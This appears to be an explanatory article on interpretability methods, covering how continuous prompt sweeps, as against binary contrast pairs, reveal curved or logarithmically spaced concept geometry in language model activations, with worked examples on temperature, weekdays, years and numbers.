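# Designing prompt sets that vary a concept continuously to reveal its geometry in language model activations

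## What is a continuous stimulus set?

A continuous stimulus set, or sweep, is a collection of prompts for a language model in which one variable, such as a temperature, a date or a person's age, takes a planned series of values while everything else in the text stays fixed or varies independently of it. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained neural networks, run the prompts through a model, record its internal state for each one and examine how that state changes with the variable. The word "stimulus" comes from psychology and neuroscience, where an experimenter might play tones of rising pitch and record how a nerve cell responds to each.

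For example, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, built 150 prompts from the template "Today it's {f} degrees Fahrenheit outside", a fixed sentence with a slot for the value. They ran the prompts through Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model from Meta. A sweep like this can reveal whether the model's internal state for 70 degrees lies between its states for 60 and 80, how the step from 30 to 40 compares in length with the step from 90 to 100, and whether the whole range runs straight or bends.

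### From text to points in space

Before a language model processes text, a program cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with an integer. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, a study of how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku determines where to break a line of text, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) point out that this sequence of integers is the model's only "sensory" input. The model turns each integer into a long vector of numbers and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. At each token position, every layer computes an update from that position and the ones before it, then adds the update to the vector already there. This running vector is the residual stream, and its value at one position after one layer is an activation.

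In Llama-3.1-8B, an activation consists of 4,096 numbers. Bhalla and colleagues recorded the activation at the last token of each prompt, after layer 19 of 32, so the temperature sweep gives 150 points in a 4,096-dimensional space.

We can't look at such a space directly, but principal component analysis (PCA) gives a first view. It finds the direction along which the points vary most, then the direction at right angles to it that holds most of the remaining variation, and so on. Plotting the first three of these components often gives a readable picture. Unlike PCA, a linear probe uses the temperature labels. The researcher fits weights $w$ and a constant $b$ so that $w \cdot x + b$ is as close as possible to the temperature for each activation $x$. The usual score is $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a probe that does no better than always guessing the average.

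### A direction or a curve

Much of interpretability rests on the idea that a concept is a direction in activation space, scaled by a strength. On this linear view the activations in the temperature sweep should follow

$$x(t) = b + s(t)\,v,$$

where $v$ is a fixed "temperature direction", $s(t)$ is a single number that depends on the temperature $t$, and $b$ collects whatever all the prompts have in common. All 150 points would then fall on one straight line. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, separate a strong form of the idea, in which every feature a network uses is a direction, from a weak form in which some features are. Counterexamples count against the strong form. The weak form is close to irrefutable, because its defender can always reply that the awkward feature was never among the "some". Lee and colleagues therefore want each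 claim to specify the model, the place in it, the feature and the dataset. A sweep forces a researcher to specify all four anyway.

The manifold view drops the requirement of straightness. As the concept's value changes, the activation may trace any smooth curve or surface, which goes by the name of a concept manifold. Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, writes the activation as a sum,

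$$x = \phi(z) + \eta(\xi),$$

in which $z$ is the value of the concept under study, $\phi(z)$ is the part of the activation that depends on it, and $\eta(\xi)$ is the contribution of everything else in the text. The adding-up of separate concepts in one vector is what the field calls superposition. Setting $\phi(z) = s(z)\,v$ gives back the linear view, so a straight line is one special case of a manifold. Both views have concepts combine by addition, and they differ over the shape that each term may take.

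A linear probe can score well even when the activations lie on a curve. Gurnee and colleagues studied how the model keeps track of the number of characters since the last line break, and a linear probe fitted after layer 1 recovered that count with an $R^2$ of 0.985. But when they averaged the layer-2 activations for each count from 1 to 150 and ran PCA on the averages, the points followed a twisting curve that looked like a helix in the first three components. A probe scores well whenever the value rises steadily along some direction, as it does along the axis of a helix.

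### The formal definition

*The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) makes "the values of a concept" and "their arrangement" precise by defining a concept, which it calls a "feature", as a metric space. This is a set $\mathcal{Z}$ of values with a distance $d$ between any two of them. For temperature, $\mathcal{Z}$ can be an interval of Fahrenheit readings with $d(x, y) = |x - y|$. For dates of the year, it is a circle with $d(x, y) = \min(|x - y|,\ 365 - |x - y|)$, so 31 December and 1 January are one day apart.

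Their basic hypothesis is that a continuous, one-to-one map $\phi$ takes each value to a point in activation space. (Strictly, $\phi$ gives a vector of length one, the direction of the concept's contribution to the activation, and a separate factor gives the concept's strength.) If $\mathcal{Z}$ is closed and bounded, this implies that the points form a shape with the same topology as the concept, meaning the same connected pieces, holes and branchings. An interval becomes a curve, a circle becomes a loop, and a set of seven separate values becomes seven separate points. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) argue in *Spokes, not a Ring* that the well-known circle of weekdays is an example of the last case.

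A curve can stretch without changing its topology, so topology doesn't determine length. To account for length, Modell and colleagues also assume that, for nearby values of the concept, the cosine similarity of their vectors (the cosine of the angle between them) is a smooth, decreasing function $g$ of the squared distance $d^2$ between the values. Two vectors of length one with cosine similarity $c$ are $\sqrt{2 - 2c}$ apart, which is roughly $\sqrt{-2g'(0)}\,d$ for a small step $d$ in the concept. The factor multiplying $d$ is the same everywhere on the curve, so the length of any path along the manifold is proportional to the length of the matching path through the concept. In the weather example, ten degrees of warming would cover the same length of curve whatever the starting temperature.

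This prediction can fail. Modell and colleagues found that GPT-2 small represents the years 1900 to 1999 in almost perfect order along a curve, with a rank correlation above 0.99, but the more recent years lay further apart than the older ones. When they measured the distance between years on the scale $\log(2019 - \text{year})$, where 2019 is the year of GPT-2's release, it matched the distance between the years' representations, with a correlation of 0.99. The researcher therefore has to guess the distance $d$, and equal spacing between calendar years was the wrong guess here.

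Most experiments that describe a "manifold" do not show everything the word implies. In mathematics, a manifold is a space that looks flat close up around every one of its points, and 150 measured activations cannot establish that. Bhalla and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that their use of the word is partly convention and partly hope. In practice, they mean a curved, low-dimensional structure that the activations appear to lie on, and they adopt the strict definition only as a working assumption. Usage elsewhere can be even looser. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026) criticizes work that applies the label to nearest-neighbour statistics without recovering shortest paths, curvature or topology.

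### Two kinds of dimension

A shape has an intrinsic dimension, the number of variables needed to locate a point on it, and an embedding dimension, the number of activation dimensions it takes up. For a straight line, both are one. A circle also has an intrinsic dimension of one, because the angle is enough to locate a point, but its embedding dimension is two. For a flat sheet, both are two, and rolling it up raises the embedding dimension to three without changing the intrinsic dimension. *Sky sphere representation in language models* (2026) reports a natural example with an intrinsic dimension of two. In Mistral Large 2, activations for stars and constellations lie on a sphere that matches their positions in the night sky.

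A concept with a single variable can occupy several dimensions in a model's activations. Character count is one variable, yet Gurnee and colleagues needed six principal components to capture 95% of the variance of their 150 averages. They explain this as a trade-off. Giving each of the 150 counts its own dimension would be wasteful, but putting them all on one line would make neighbouring counts too hard to tell apart, so the curve ripples through a handful of dimensions.

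Modell and colleagues offer a complementary reason, based on the fact that each layer reads the residual stream largely through linear operations. If temperatures lay in order on a straight line, any linear function along that line could only rise or only fall as temperature increased. A layer could not read off, in one linear step, a signal for pleasant weather that is high at 70 degrees and low at both 20 and 110. If the line is bent into an arc, the layer can read off this signal, because some direction now points towards the middle of the arc. More complex functions of temperature require more bends, and so more dimensions.

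### From a template to a tested shape

The first step in designing a sweep is to choose the variable, and the quantity a researcher has in mind may not be the one the model represents. Lee and colleagues describe a small network trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a disc was black or white were only 62 to 75% accurate, while probes for whether it belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent reached 99%. Gurnee and colleagues report that they, too, first trained probes on quantities that the model did not represent cleanly. A badly chosen variable blurs the structure in the results, and a researcher can easily conclude that there is none.

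The number and range of the values limit what geometry the set can reveal. Once the overall mean is subtracted, the average activations for $k$ values span at most $k - 1$ dimensions, so the averages for two temperatures always lie on a line and those for three always lie in a plane, however the model represents the temperatures in between. A set of dates that stopped in June would show an open arc where the full year might show a loop.

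The text around the values must be chosen just as carefully. Modell's method assumes that the value $z$ and the rest of the content $\xi$ are statistically independent. If the hot days in a sweep came in sentences about beaches and the cold ones in sentences about snow, $\eta(\xi)$ would change with $\phi(z)$, and no later analysis of those prompts could separate the two. A single fixed template prevents this, but the resulting shape may be specific to that sentence. Bhalla and colleagues used one template for temperature and others for ages, years and colours.

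Recording activations requires choosing a read site, which is a token position and a layer. In the weather template, the last token is "outside", which comes after the number, so the temperature can influence the activation there. Reading at "Today" would give 150 identical vectors, because the model processes text from left to right and the number has not yet appeared. Gupta and colleagues expect the early and middle layers to hold the concept itself and the late layers to hold the upcoming output, so reading at a late layer risks recording the geometry of the model's next word instead.

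When several prompts share a value, researchers average their activations into a centroid so that differences in wording partly cancel out. Gupta and colleagues put the seven days of the week into 20 templates, such as "On {day}, she missed her train", and averaged the 140 activations into seven centroids, one for each day. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) uses questions such as "What day comes two days after Monday?" and averages over all the questions with the same answer. Grouping them by the day named in the question would have mixed several answers into each centroid. If the prompts for one value form two clusters, their mean falls in the empty space between them, where it can be mistaken for an intermediate value that no prompt produced.

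After computing the centroids, the researcher examines their shape, usually with PCA and often by fitting a smooth curve through them. Numerical tests of shape can then support the visual judgment. Bhalla and colleagues classify their temperature points as a line, their weekdays as a circle and their years as a helix. Plotting too few components can be misleading. Earlier work had shown weekday and month activations from Mistral 7B as flat circles, but when Modell and colleagues plotted them in three dimensions, the circles also curved up and down.

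The last step is to test whether the model uses the shape. Lee and colleagues stress the difference between information that a probe can decode from an activation and information that later layers use, and only an intervention can test for use. Bhalla and colleagues intervened by steering, which means shifting the model's activations. They took a prompt from near the middle of the temperature range, appended ", which is", and moved its layer-19 activation step by step along a path through the averages of successive temperature bands. At each step they tracked the probabilities of the next words "freezing", "cold", "chilly", "nice", "warm", "hot" and "burning", which changed smoothly along the path. A cruder test is to delete the shape. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the dimensions that hold the character count, the model's predictions became much worse only where the next token was a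 line break, and *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) applies the same kind of deletion to Llama-3.1-8B. These tests can miss an effect if they measure the wrong output. If Bhalla and colleagues had tracked words unrelated to warmth, even a temperature curve that the model relies on would have seemed unused.

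## Why can positive and negative examples not show a curve?

A binary contrast set labels each example only as having a concept or lacking it. According to Modell, early work on superposition focused on concepts that are either present or absent, and this work motivated many of the methods that interpretability researchers use today. Binary sets are easy to build and often work well, but their labels contain no middle values, so a straight line and a curve with the same endpoints give the same result.

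### From pairs of prompts to a direction

Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, introduced a widely used recipe. Each of their prompt pairs repeats one multiple-choice question and ends it with a different answer letter, A or B. One letter stands for the behaviour under study, such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and the other for its opposite, so the two prompts differ in a single token. With $x_i^+$ and $x_i^-$ as the activations at the answer letter in pair $i$, the direction is

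$$v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(x_i^+ - x_i^-\right) = \mu^+ - \mu^-.$$

The average of the pair differences is the difference between the two class means, $\mu^+$ and $\mu^-$. Pairing still helps because it reduces the noise from whatever the two prompts have in common. The effect of the answer letters cancels only if A and B are the positive answer equally often. This balance matters because the activations always clustered by letter, and they began to cluster by behaviour too only about a third of the way through the layers.

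Panickssery and colleagues steer the model by adding a multiple of $v$ to the activation at every token after the user's prompt. In the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, adding $v$ itself raised the average probability of "corrigible" answers, which accept changes by the model's developers, from 0.57 to 0.83. Subtracting $v$ lowered the probability to 0.45.

A linear classifier is the other common way to get a direction from two classes. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) compared it with the difference of means on true and false statements from fixed templates such as "The city of [city] is in [country]". Suppose truth lies along one direction, and an unrelated feature that also varies in the data lies along another that isn't perpendicular to it. Logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, tilts away from the truth direction to reduce interference from the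 unrelated feature, which helps it classify statements. The difference of means stays on the truth direction as long as the unrelated feature has the same average in both classes.

Their intervention experiment supports this much more strongly for one model than for another. They took directions from the city statements and added them to the activations of false statements about Spanish words. On their scale, 0 means no effect and 1 means the model accepts false statements as confidently as true ones. In the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, the logistic regression direction scored 0.13 and the difference-of-means direction scored 0.77. In the 70-billion-parameter version, the scores were 0.55 and 0.58.

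The two methods can disagree even more. *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026) reports classifier and mean-difference directions for the same ethical values that are almost perpendicular, with cosine similarities between 0.01 and 0.09. Part of the gap probably comes from the labels, which also differed. The classifier separated text that involves a value from text that doesn't, while the mean difference measured how activations shift when the model writes text that emphasizes the value.

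Researchers still build directions from two means. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) wanted to measure how far a chat model has drifted from its default character as a helpful assistant. They had three open-weight models play 275 roles, such as editor, jester and ghost, and generated 1,200 answers per role. They then subtracted the mean activation over the roles from the mean activation of the default assistant. The result pointed in roughly the same direction as the first principal component of the roles, with a cosine similarity above 0.71 at the middle layer of each model. It took between 4 and 19 components to account for 70% of the variance among the roles, so characters also differ in many ways that the axis leaves out. Another language model had graded each answer as full, partial or no role-play, but the researchers computed the axis from only full role-play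 and the default assistant, leaving out the partial cases, which might show what lies in between.

Many other concepts that researchers treat as binary are graded. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts formal prompts such as "Draft a professional email summarizing quarterly performance" with informal ones such as "Text a friend about how the quarter went". A note to a colleague would fall between the two, but a set of such pairs leaves it out.

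### A half circle with two labelled ends

A simple example shows what the missing middle can hide. Rescale temperature to a number $t$ that runs from 0 for the coldest day to 1 for the hottest, and suppose that a model represents it in two dimensions as

$$(x, y) = (\cos \pi t,\ \sin \pi t).$$

This is a half circle. The coldest day is at $(1, 0)$, the hottest at $(-1, 0)$ and a mild day, with $t = 1/2$, at $(0, 1)$. A contrast set of the coldest and hottest days gives the difference $(-2, 0)$. A researcher who assumed a straight line between those two days would expect the mild day at the midpoint, $(0, 0)$, but its actual position is one unit away, half the length of the line.

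If the model represented temperature on a straight line between the same two ends, the difference between the two means would again be $(-2, 0)$. Adding more cold and hot prompts only makes the estimates of these means more precise.

The midpoint $(0, 0)$ is also the centre of the circle, so it is equally far from every temperature. Steering halfway from cold to hot along the difference vector would therefore produce an activation that doesn't resemble any one temperature more than the others. Wurgaft and colleagues use a straight path like this as the baseline for steering along a fitted curve.

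A linear classifier has a related limitation. Its boundary between cold and hot is the vertical line $x = 0$, so it gives a neutral score to both the mild day at $(0, 1)$ and the point $(0, 0)$. That score seems right for the mild day, but if prompts that mention no temperature had their activations at $(0, 0)$, the classifier could not separate "moderate" from "not applicable".

Choosing different pairs changes the direction. The step from cold to mild is $(-1, 1)$ and the step from mild to hot is $(-1, -1)$. Their dot product is $1 - 1 = 0$, so they are perpendicular. If one researcher built a contrast set for warming from cold and mild days, and another built one from mild and hot days, they could conclude that they had found unrelated concepts.

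The method can fail completely on a full circle. If the время of year $t$, running from 0 to 1, is represented at $(\cos 2\pi t, \sin 2\pi t)$, the start and end of the year are both at $(1, 0)$, so their difference is zero. Comparing two halves of the year gives a nonzero difference, but its direction depends on where the year is divided. Comparing January to June with July to December gives a vertical direction, and moving both boundaries by three months rotates it by 90 degrees.

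Binary data can still contain hints of a curve. Pairs at different places along a curve have differences that point in different directions, as they did for cold to mild and mild to hot. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2026) found that, across 36 datasets of two-option questions, steering worked more reliably where the pair differences agreed in direction and where the two classes separated well along the mean difference. Braun concludes that steering is unreliable when a single direction approximates the model's representation poorly. *Curveball Steering* (2026) finds that the local steering direction varies across activation space. A curve would explain both results, but so would pairs that differ in irrelevant content, or a behaviour that is a mixture of several. Braun's data has no labels for the degree of a behaviour, so we can't tell from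 it which explanation is right.

### Why a good linear fit does not prove a line

Collecting middle values doesn't solve the problem if the researcher only fits a linear probe to them. For example, on the same half circle, with $t$ spread evenly from 0 to 1, the researcher could fit a linear probe that predicts $t$ from $x$ and $y$.

Around the middle value $t = 1/2$, the coordinate $y$ is symmetric, while $t - 1/2$ and $x$ both change sign. So $y$ has no covariance with $t$ or with $x$, and the best linear fit ignores it. $R^2$ is then the squared correlation between $t$ and $x$. The mean of $x$ is zero, which gives

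$$\mathrm{Var}(t) = \frac{1}{12}, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(x) = \frac{1}{2}, \qquad \mathrm{Cov}(t, x) = \int_0^1 t \cos \pi t \, dt = -\frac{2}{\pi^2},$$

and therefore

$$R^2 = \frac{(2/\pi^2)^2}{\frac{1}{12} \cdot \frac{1}{2}} = \frac{96}{\pi^4} \approx 0.986.$$

The probe predicts $\hat{t} = \tfrac{1}{2} - \tfrac{4}{\pi^2}\cos \pi t$, with a root-mean-square error of about 0.035, or 3.5 degrees on a scale from 0 to 100 degrees. The path makes a half-turn between its ends, but a researcher who saw only the probe's score would have little reason to suspect that it curves.

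The score for the twisting character-count curve is 0.985, nearly the same as for the half circle. Gurnee and colleagues warn that this score doesn't show that the model represents the count along a single line. The two scores are close by coincidence, because the curves have different shapes and only the measured activations contain noise.

Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) show in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* that a linear probe can score highly on an untrained network. They fed two variables through a fixed set of random cosine functions and then through a small neural network with random weights. Once the network was about 100 units wide, the probe could recover both variables almost perfectly. In a wider version, the activations formed a saddle-shaped surface.

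They recommend also running the regression in reverse, predicting the activation from the variable. This reverse $R^2$ is the share of the activations' total variance that a straight-line function of the variable explains. On the half circle, $t$ predicts $x$ as well as before but predicts none of the variation in $y$, which holds 16% of the total variance, so the reverse $R^2$ is about 0.83, compared with 0.986 for the forward fit. For the random network, the reverse $R^2$ levelled off near 0.2.

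A low reverse score may mean that the variable follows a curve, or that the activations vary for reasons unrelated to it. DINOv3, an image model from Meta, had a forward $R^2$ of 0.88 and a reverse $R^2$ of 0.18 for the positions of people and animals in drawn scenes. Those scenes also varied in other respects, such as skin colour and the direction each person faced, so the low score does not measure curvature. Kutluozen and colleagues say that a variable encoded faithfully along a curve would also score low on this test. A sweep with one fixed template reduces unrelated variation, because only the words in the slot change from prompt to prompt.

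Modell found a linear readout and a bent curve in the same language model activations. He took the names of about 29,500 songs, films and books and recorded the activations of Llama 2-7b at the last token of each. He then searched for smooth functions of the release date that a linear probe could predict from these activations. The best-predicted function was almost exactly the date itself, which agrees with earlier reports of a linear representation of time. But the probe could also predict other functions, including some that roughly pick out single decades, although with a modest $R^2$ of 0.34 to 0.44. As with the signal for pleasant weather, a linear readout can be high for the 1980s and low before and after only if the curve bends.

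### When two classes are enough

Some concepts have no intermediate values. Marks and Tegmark restrict "truth" to whether a simple factual statement is correct, so "The city of Denver is in Vietnam" is false, not partly true. A prompt in French and its English translation also fall into two clear classes. For such concepts, intermediate prompts would be artificial, and a binary contrast set is appropriate.

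Comparing positive and negative examples also takes little data and compute. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) derives each of ten language directions from 36 matched prompts, an English text and its translation, and each of nine programming-language directions from 30. Panickssery and colleagues computed a steering vector in less than five minutes on one graphics processor. A sweep of 20 values with the same number of prompts per value needs ten times as many prompts as a comparison of two classes, and its template has to sound natural for all 20 values.

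Matched pairs can also control the wording tightly, but only if the researcher balances the two classes. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) cautions that a difference of means can reflect differences in topic, writing style or length, and that some imbalance may remain even after deliberate balancing. The formality prompts above have this problem, since they differ in medium and audience as well as tone.

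In true statements about cities, the city and the country are also closely associated, as with Beijing and China, so a direction found from these statements may partly track association rather than truth. Marks and Tegmark also used negated statements, which reverse this link, because "The city of Beijing is not in China" is false despite the association. In one of the middle layers of the 13-billion-parameter model, the direction separating true from false plain statements was nearly perpendicular to the one for negated statements. Classifiers trained on both kinds of statement generalized better to other topics.

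A difference of means can be used directly for steering, and its effect can be close to linear over a moderate range. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) built directions for 67 behaviours, such as concision and thoroughness, in three open-weight models. Between 47 and 52 of the directions, depending on the model, reliably changed the intended behaviour. The researchers tested these at five steering strengths, within a range chosen to keep the text coherent, and had another language model score the output from 1 to 4. The scores changed almost linearly with steering strength.

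This result is not evidence of a linear representation, because the researchers themselves moved the activations along a straight line. The scores measure how the model responds to those artificial activations, which may differ from the ones it produces when it writes a moderately concise answer on its own. Steering too far along the line can also change the kind of effect. When Lu and colleagues steered slightly away from the assistant, the models took on other roles more readily, but stronger steering often produced a mystical, theatrical style.

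The table compares the claims that a researcher can test with each design.

| Claim | Binary contrast set | Sweep |
|---|---|---|
| The two extremes have different mean activations | Yes | Yes |
| A given direction leads from one extreme to the other | Yes, from a few dozen pairs | Yes, with more prompts |
| Moving activations along that direction changes the output | Yes, by steering | Yes, by steering |
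| Intermediate values lie on the line between the extremes | No | Yes, for the values sampled |
| The values form a loop | No | Yes, if they cover the whole cycle |
| Equal steps in the value give equal steps in activation space | No | Yes, for the values sampled |

### Graded data can come out straight

A sweep can test for a curve without assuming there is one. The smallest useful sweep has three values, and the researcher checks how far the middle centroid lies from the line through the outer two. That distance is 1 on the half circle with $t = 0$, $1/2$ and $1$, and zero apart from noise on a straight representation. Distance to the midpoint of the outer two would be the wrong measure, because uneven spacing, like that of the years in GPT-2, can move the middle centroid away from the midpoint even when the representation is straight.

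In their simulation, Kutluozen and colleagues trained the small network to output its two input variables through a linear readout, and added weight decay, a penalty on large weights. The activations ended up on a flat plane, even though the random cosine functions had bent the inputs and the network was nonlinear. Two principal components held 99.6% of the variance, and the reverse $R^2$ was 0.99. The forward fit was perfect with or without the penalty, but without it the reverse $R^2$ fell to 0.78. Their explanation is that reading a variable from a direction with little variance takes large weights, so the penalty pushes the variables into the directions where the activations vary most.

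They doubt that general-purpose models will often reach this extreme, because self-supervised training, in which a model learns from raw data without labels, doesn't favour any set of variables that a researcher might pick. That is a reason to expect some curvature in how a language model represents temperature or age, though the simulation shows that a straight result is also possible. A straight result holds only for the range that the sweep covers. Between $t = 0.45$ and $t = 0.55$, the half circle departs from a straight line by about 1% of its radius, which a researcher could easily miss in noisy activations.

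## Which values should a sweep include?

The values in a sweep affect the shape a researcher sees, even for the same model. Published sweeps differ widely in the values they include. Bhalla and colleagues used 150 temperatures, 99 ages and 199 years. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (Cacioli, 2026) used only 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000, 19 durations from one second to one year, and 14 distances from one metre to 1,000 kilometres.

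### How many values are enough?

Subtracting the overall mean makes the $n$ centroids sum to zero, so they span at most $n - 1$ dimensions, which is six for the days of the week and eleven for the months. If a model represents the week along a curve that winds through ten dimensions, seven centroids can't show all ten.

A smooth loop is a sum of waves that make one, two, three or more turns per cycle, and each wave takes up two dimensions, one for its sine and one for its cosine. With seven evenly spaced days, we can distinguish only three of these waves, which fill the six dimensions that seven points can span. A wave with eight turns per week makes one and one-seventh turns from each day to the next, so on all seven days it has the same values as a wave with one turn per week. The two differ only at times between the days, which the sweep doesn't sample.

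Adding intermediate values raises the limit. Bhalla and colleagues combined a clock time with the day in the template "It's {time} on day", which gave them 420 prompts for the week. For the year, a researcher can use the 365 dates instead of only the 12 months.

Three values are enough to detect a bend but not to identify its shape. A circle passes through any three centroids that don't lie on a line, as do infinitely many other curves, so a perfect fit to three centroids is not evidence of a circle. A fourth centroid can fall off the circle, which makes it the first real test, but activations are noisy and a researcher needs several more values before a good fit means much. Even the seven weekdays are too few to settle whether their centroids form a circle.

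A sweep with few values also makes linear probes uninformative. Cacioli's probe had 4,096 weights and only 26 numbers to fit, and it reached an $R^2$ of 1.0 at every layer. A probe with that many weights could match almost any 26 labels, so the score couldn't show which layers represented magnitude best.

### Even or logarithmic spacing?

In a sweep of every whole number from 1 to 1,000, 90% of the values exceed 100, so PCA mostly describes those values. On a logarithmic grid, neighbouring values differ by a constant ratio, so a third of the values fall in each of the ranges 1 to 10, 10 to 100 and 100 to 1,000.

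A made-up example shows how much this matters. Suppose a model represents numbers along a path with three straight legs, one per decade, each one unit long and at right angles to the other two. The number 1 is at $(0,0,0)$, 10 is at $(1,0,0)$, 100 is at $(1,1,0)$ and 1,000 is at $(1,1,1)$. Within each leg, position is linear in the logarithm of the number. The table shows the PCA results for the two grids.

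| | Every whole number | Fine logarithmic grid |
|---|---|---|
| Values above 100 | 90% | 33% |
| Variance on components 1, 2 and 3 | 85%, 14%, 1% | 77%, 15%, 8% |
| Components needed for 95% of the variance | 2 | 3 |
| Length of each decade on component 1 | 0.03, 0.27, 0.96 | 0.41, 0.82, 0.41 |

A researcher who keeps enough components to explain 95% of the variance would conclude that the path is two-dimensional when using the even grid, but three-dimensional when using the logarithmic one. Only about 1% of the even grid's points lie between 1 and 10, so that segment of the path contributes little to the variance.

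The last row matters for claims about spacing. In the full space, the distances between the centroids for 1 and 10, 10 and 100, and 100 and 1,000 are equal, and they are the same on either grid. The first component distorts them. On the even grid, it makes each decade look several times longer than the one before, as if the model spaced numbers almost evenly. On the logarithmic grid, it makes the middle decade look twice as long as its neighbours.

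Population geneticists met this problem earlier, because they use PCA to map genetic differences between groups of people. In *A Genealogical Interpretation of Principal Components Analysis*, McVean (2009) modelled nine populations on a square lattice that exchange migrants with their neighbours. PCA reproduced the lattice when the samples from each population were equal, but distorted it when they were unequal, with the same migration. McVean concluded that equal sampling was the only remedy. *Principal Component Analyses (PCA)-based findings in population genetic studies are highly biased* disputes this, arguing that equal samples give an accurate map only when the populations are also arranged symmetrically. The made-up model supports this objection, because the logarithmic grid samples each decade equally and still stretches the middle one.

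Leaving out the middle of a range, as a binary contrast set does, causes a different error. *Population Structure and Eigenanalysis* describes a gradual genetic change across a continent. If geneticists sample only the two ends, they see two separate clusters instead of the gradient that more uniform sampling reveals.

The range matters as well as the spacing, because a logarithmic curve looks straight over a short stretch. The logarithm departs from a straight line by at most 1.3% of its total rise between 900 and 1,000, but by up to 58% between 1 and 1,000. A sweep from 900 to 1,000 would therefore look almost linear whether or not the model compresses numbers logarithmically.

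### Do models space numbers logarithmically?

In *Number Representations in LLMs*, AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025) tested for a logarithmic number line in six open-weight models. They used groups of numbers around the powers of ten: 1 to 20, 81 to 120, 981 to 1,020 and so on. Each prompt contained three examples of a random number, an equals sign and the same number again, followed by the target number and an equals sign. They read the activation at the final equals sign and kept only the numbers that the model then repeated correctly.

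They used PCA to project the activations onto one dimension, at the layer where that dimension explained the largest share of the variance. They then averaged the positions in each group and estimated $\beta$, the ratio of each step's length to that of the step before. If $\beta = 1$, the distance from 10 to 100 is the same as the distance from 100 to 1,000, which is logarithmic spacing. An evenly spaced number line would give $\beta = 10$, and a value below 1 means the model compresses large numbers even more than a logarithm does.

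The estimates of $\beta$ ranged from 0.54 for Pythia-2.8B to 1.33 for the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, with Mistral 7B at 1.05. In five of the models the numbers were nearly in order, with rank correlations of 0.93 to 0.97. The exception was Llama-3.1-8B, whose correlation was only 0.41, so its $\beta$ of 1.14 is weak evidence about spacing. In Pythia, random letter strings of matching length were almost as well ordered as numbers (0.89 against 0.94), so length may account for part of the pattern.

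AlQuabeh and colleagues also replaced PCA with partial least squares (PLS), which finds a direction that varies with given labels. With the numbers themselves as labels, $\beta$ rose to between 1.15 and 14.87. They explain that PLS stretches the projection towards its labels and so hides the compression. The scale of the labels is therefore a choice too. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) fits a linear probe to the base-2 logarithm of each number, which builds in a logarithmic scale from the start.

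The grouped grid doesn't force a logarithmic result. If a model placed numbers evenly along a straight line, the same grid would give a $\beta$ near 10. But the single PCA component captured only 31 to 60% of the variance, and if the numbers follow a bent path, their spacing on that component depends on the grid, as in the made-up model. The study is therefore good evidence against even spacing, but weaker evidence for any particular value of $\beta$. The grid also skips the numbers from 121 to 980, so it can't show how the model spaces numbers in that range.

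Cacioli compared distances in the full activation space instead of along a single component. He placed the 26 numbers in five sentences each, averaged the activations for each number and measured the distances between all 325 pairs. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, at the layers with the best fit, the difference between two numbers' logarithms explained 83 to 88% of the variance in these distances, while the plain difference explained 14 to 32%. The logarithmic difference fit better at all 16 layers in the second half of both Llama and Mistral 7B.

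Cacioli spaced his 26 numbers roughly logarithmically. Twenty of them were 100 or below, so 190 of the 325 pairs compare two numbers in that range. He also says that his method can't distinguish a logarithm from other smooth compressions. The two studies together make even spacing unlikely for numbers from 1 to 1,000 in these models, but the exact form of the compression is still unresolved.

### Durations and the spacing of their labels

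*Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling* (Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues, 2025) extended the question to time. One set of prompts describes three people's activities, with durations from one day to four years, and asks who finishes first. Another gives frequencies from daily to once every six years and asks who does something more often. The researchers proposed several shapes, fitted a linear projection of the activations to each, and scored the match on held-out examples.

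A logarithmic line scored highest for both sets. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it scored 2.71 for durations, against 1.63 for an evenly spaced line, and 3.70 against 2.14 for frequencies. But Tiblias and colleagues point out that their labels were logarithmically spaced, and they leave open whether the compression comes from the models or from their synthetic dataset.

Their list of durations shows how strong the effect could be. Of its 38 entries, 13 are at most 10 days, 14 are between 11 and 100 days, and 11 are longer. An even grid over the same four years would place 93% of its values above 100 days. If the activations encoded only the order of the durations, and the projection spaced them equally, the result would resemble a logarithmic scale for the actual list and a linear scale for a list of 100, 200, 300 days and so on.

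Mixed units add to the problem. The list goes from days to weeks, months and years, each several times longer than the last, so the unit word alone sorts the durations into roughly logarithmic groups. Cacioli found that the same amount in two units, such as "120 seconds" and "2 minutes", produced less similar activations than different amounts in one unit. His durations also mixed units, so his finding of logarithmic spacing for time has the same weakness. A sweep in a single unit with evenly spaced values would test the compression more fairly.

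Calendar years need a different grid because they have no natural starting point near zero. On the $\log(2019 - \text{year})$ scale that Modell and colleagues matched to GPT-2's representations of years, the step from 1998 to 1999 is almost six times as long as the step from 1900 to 1901. A researcher with room for only 30 years should therefore include more recent years than early ones.

### Cycles and repeating patterns

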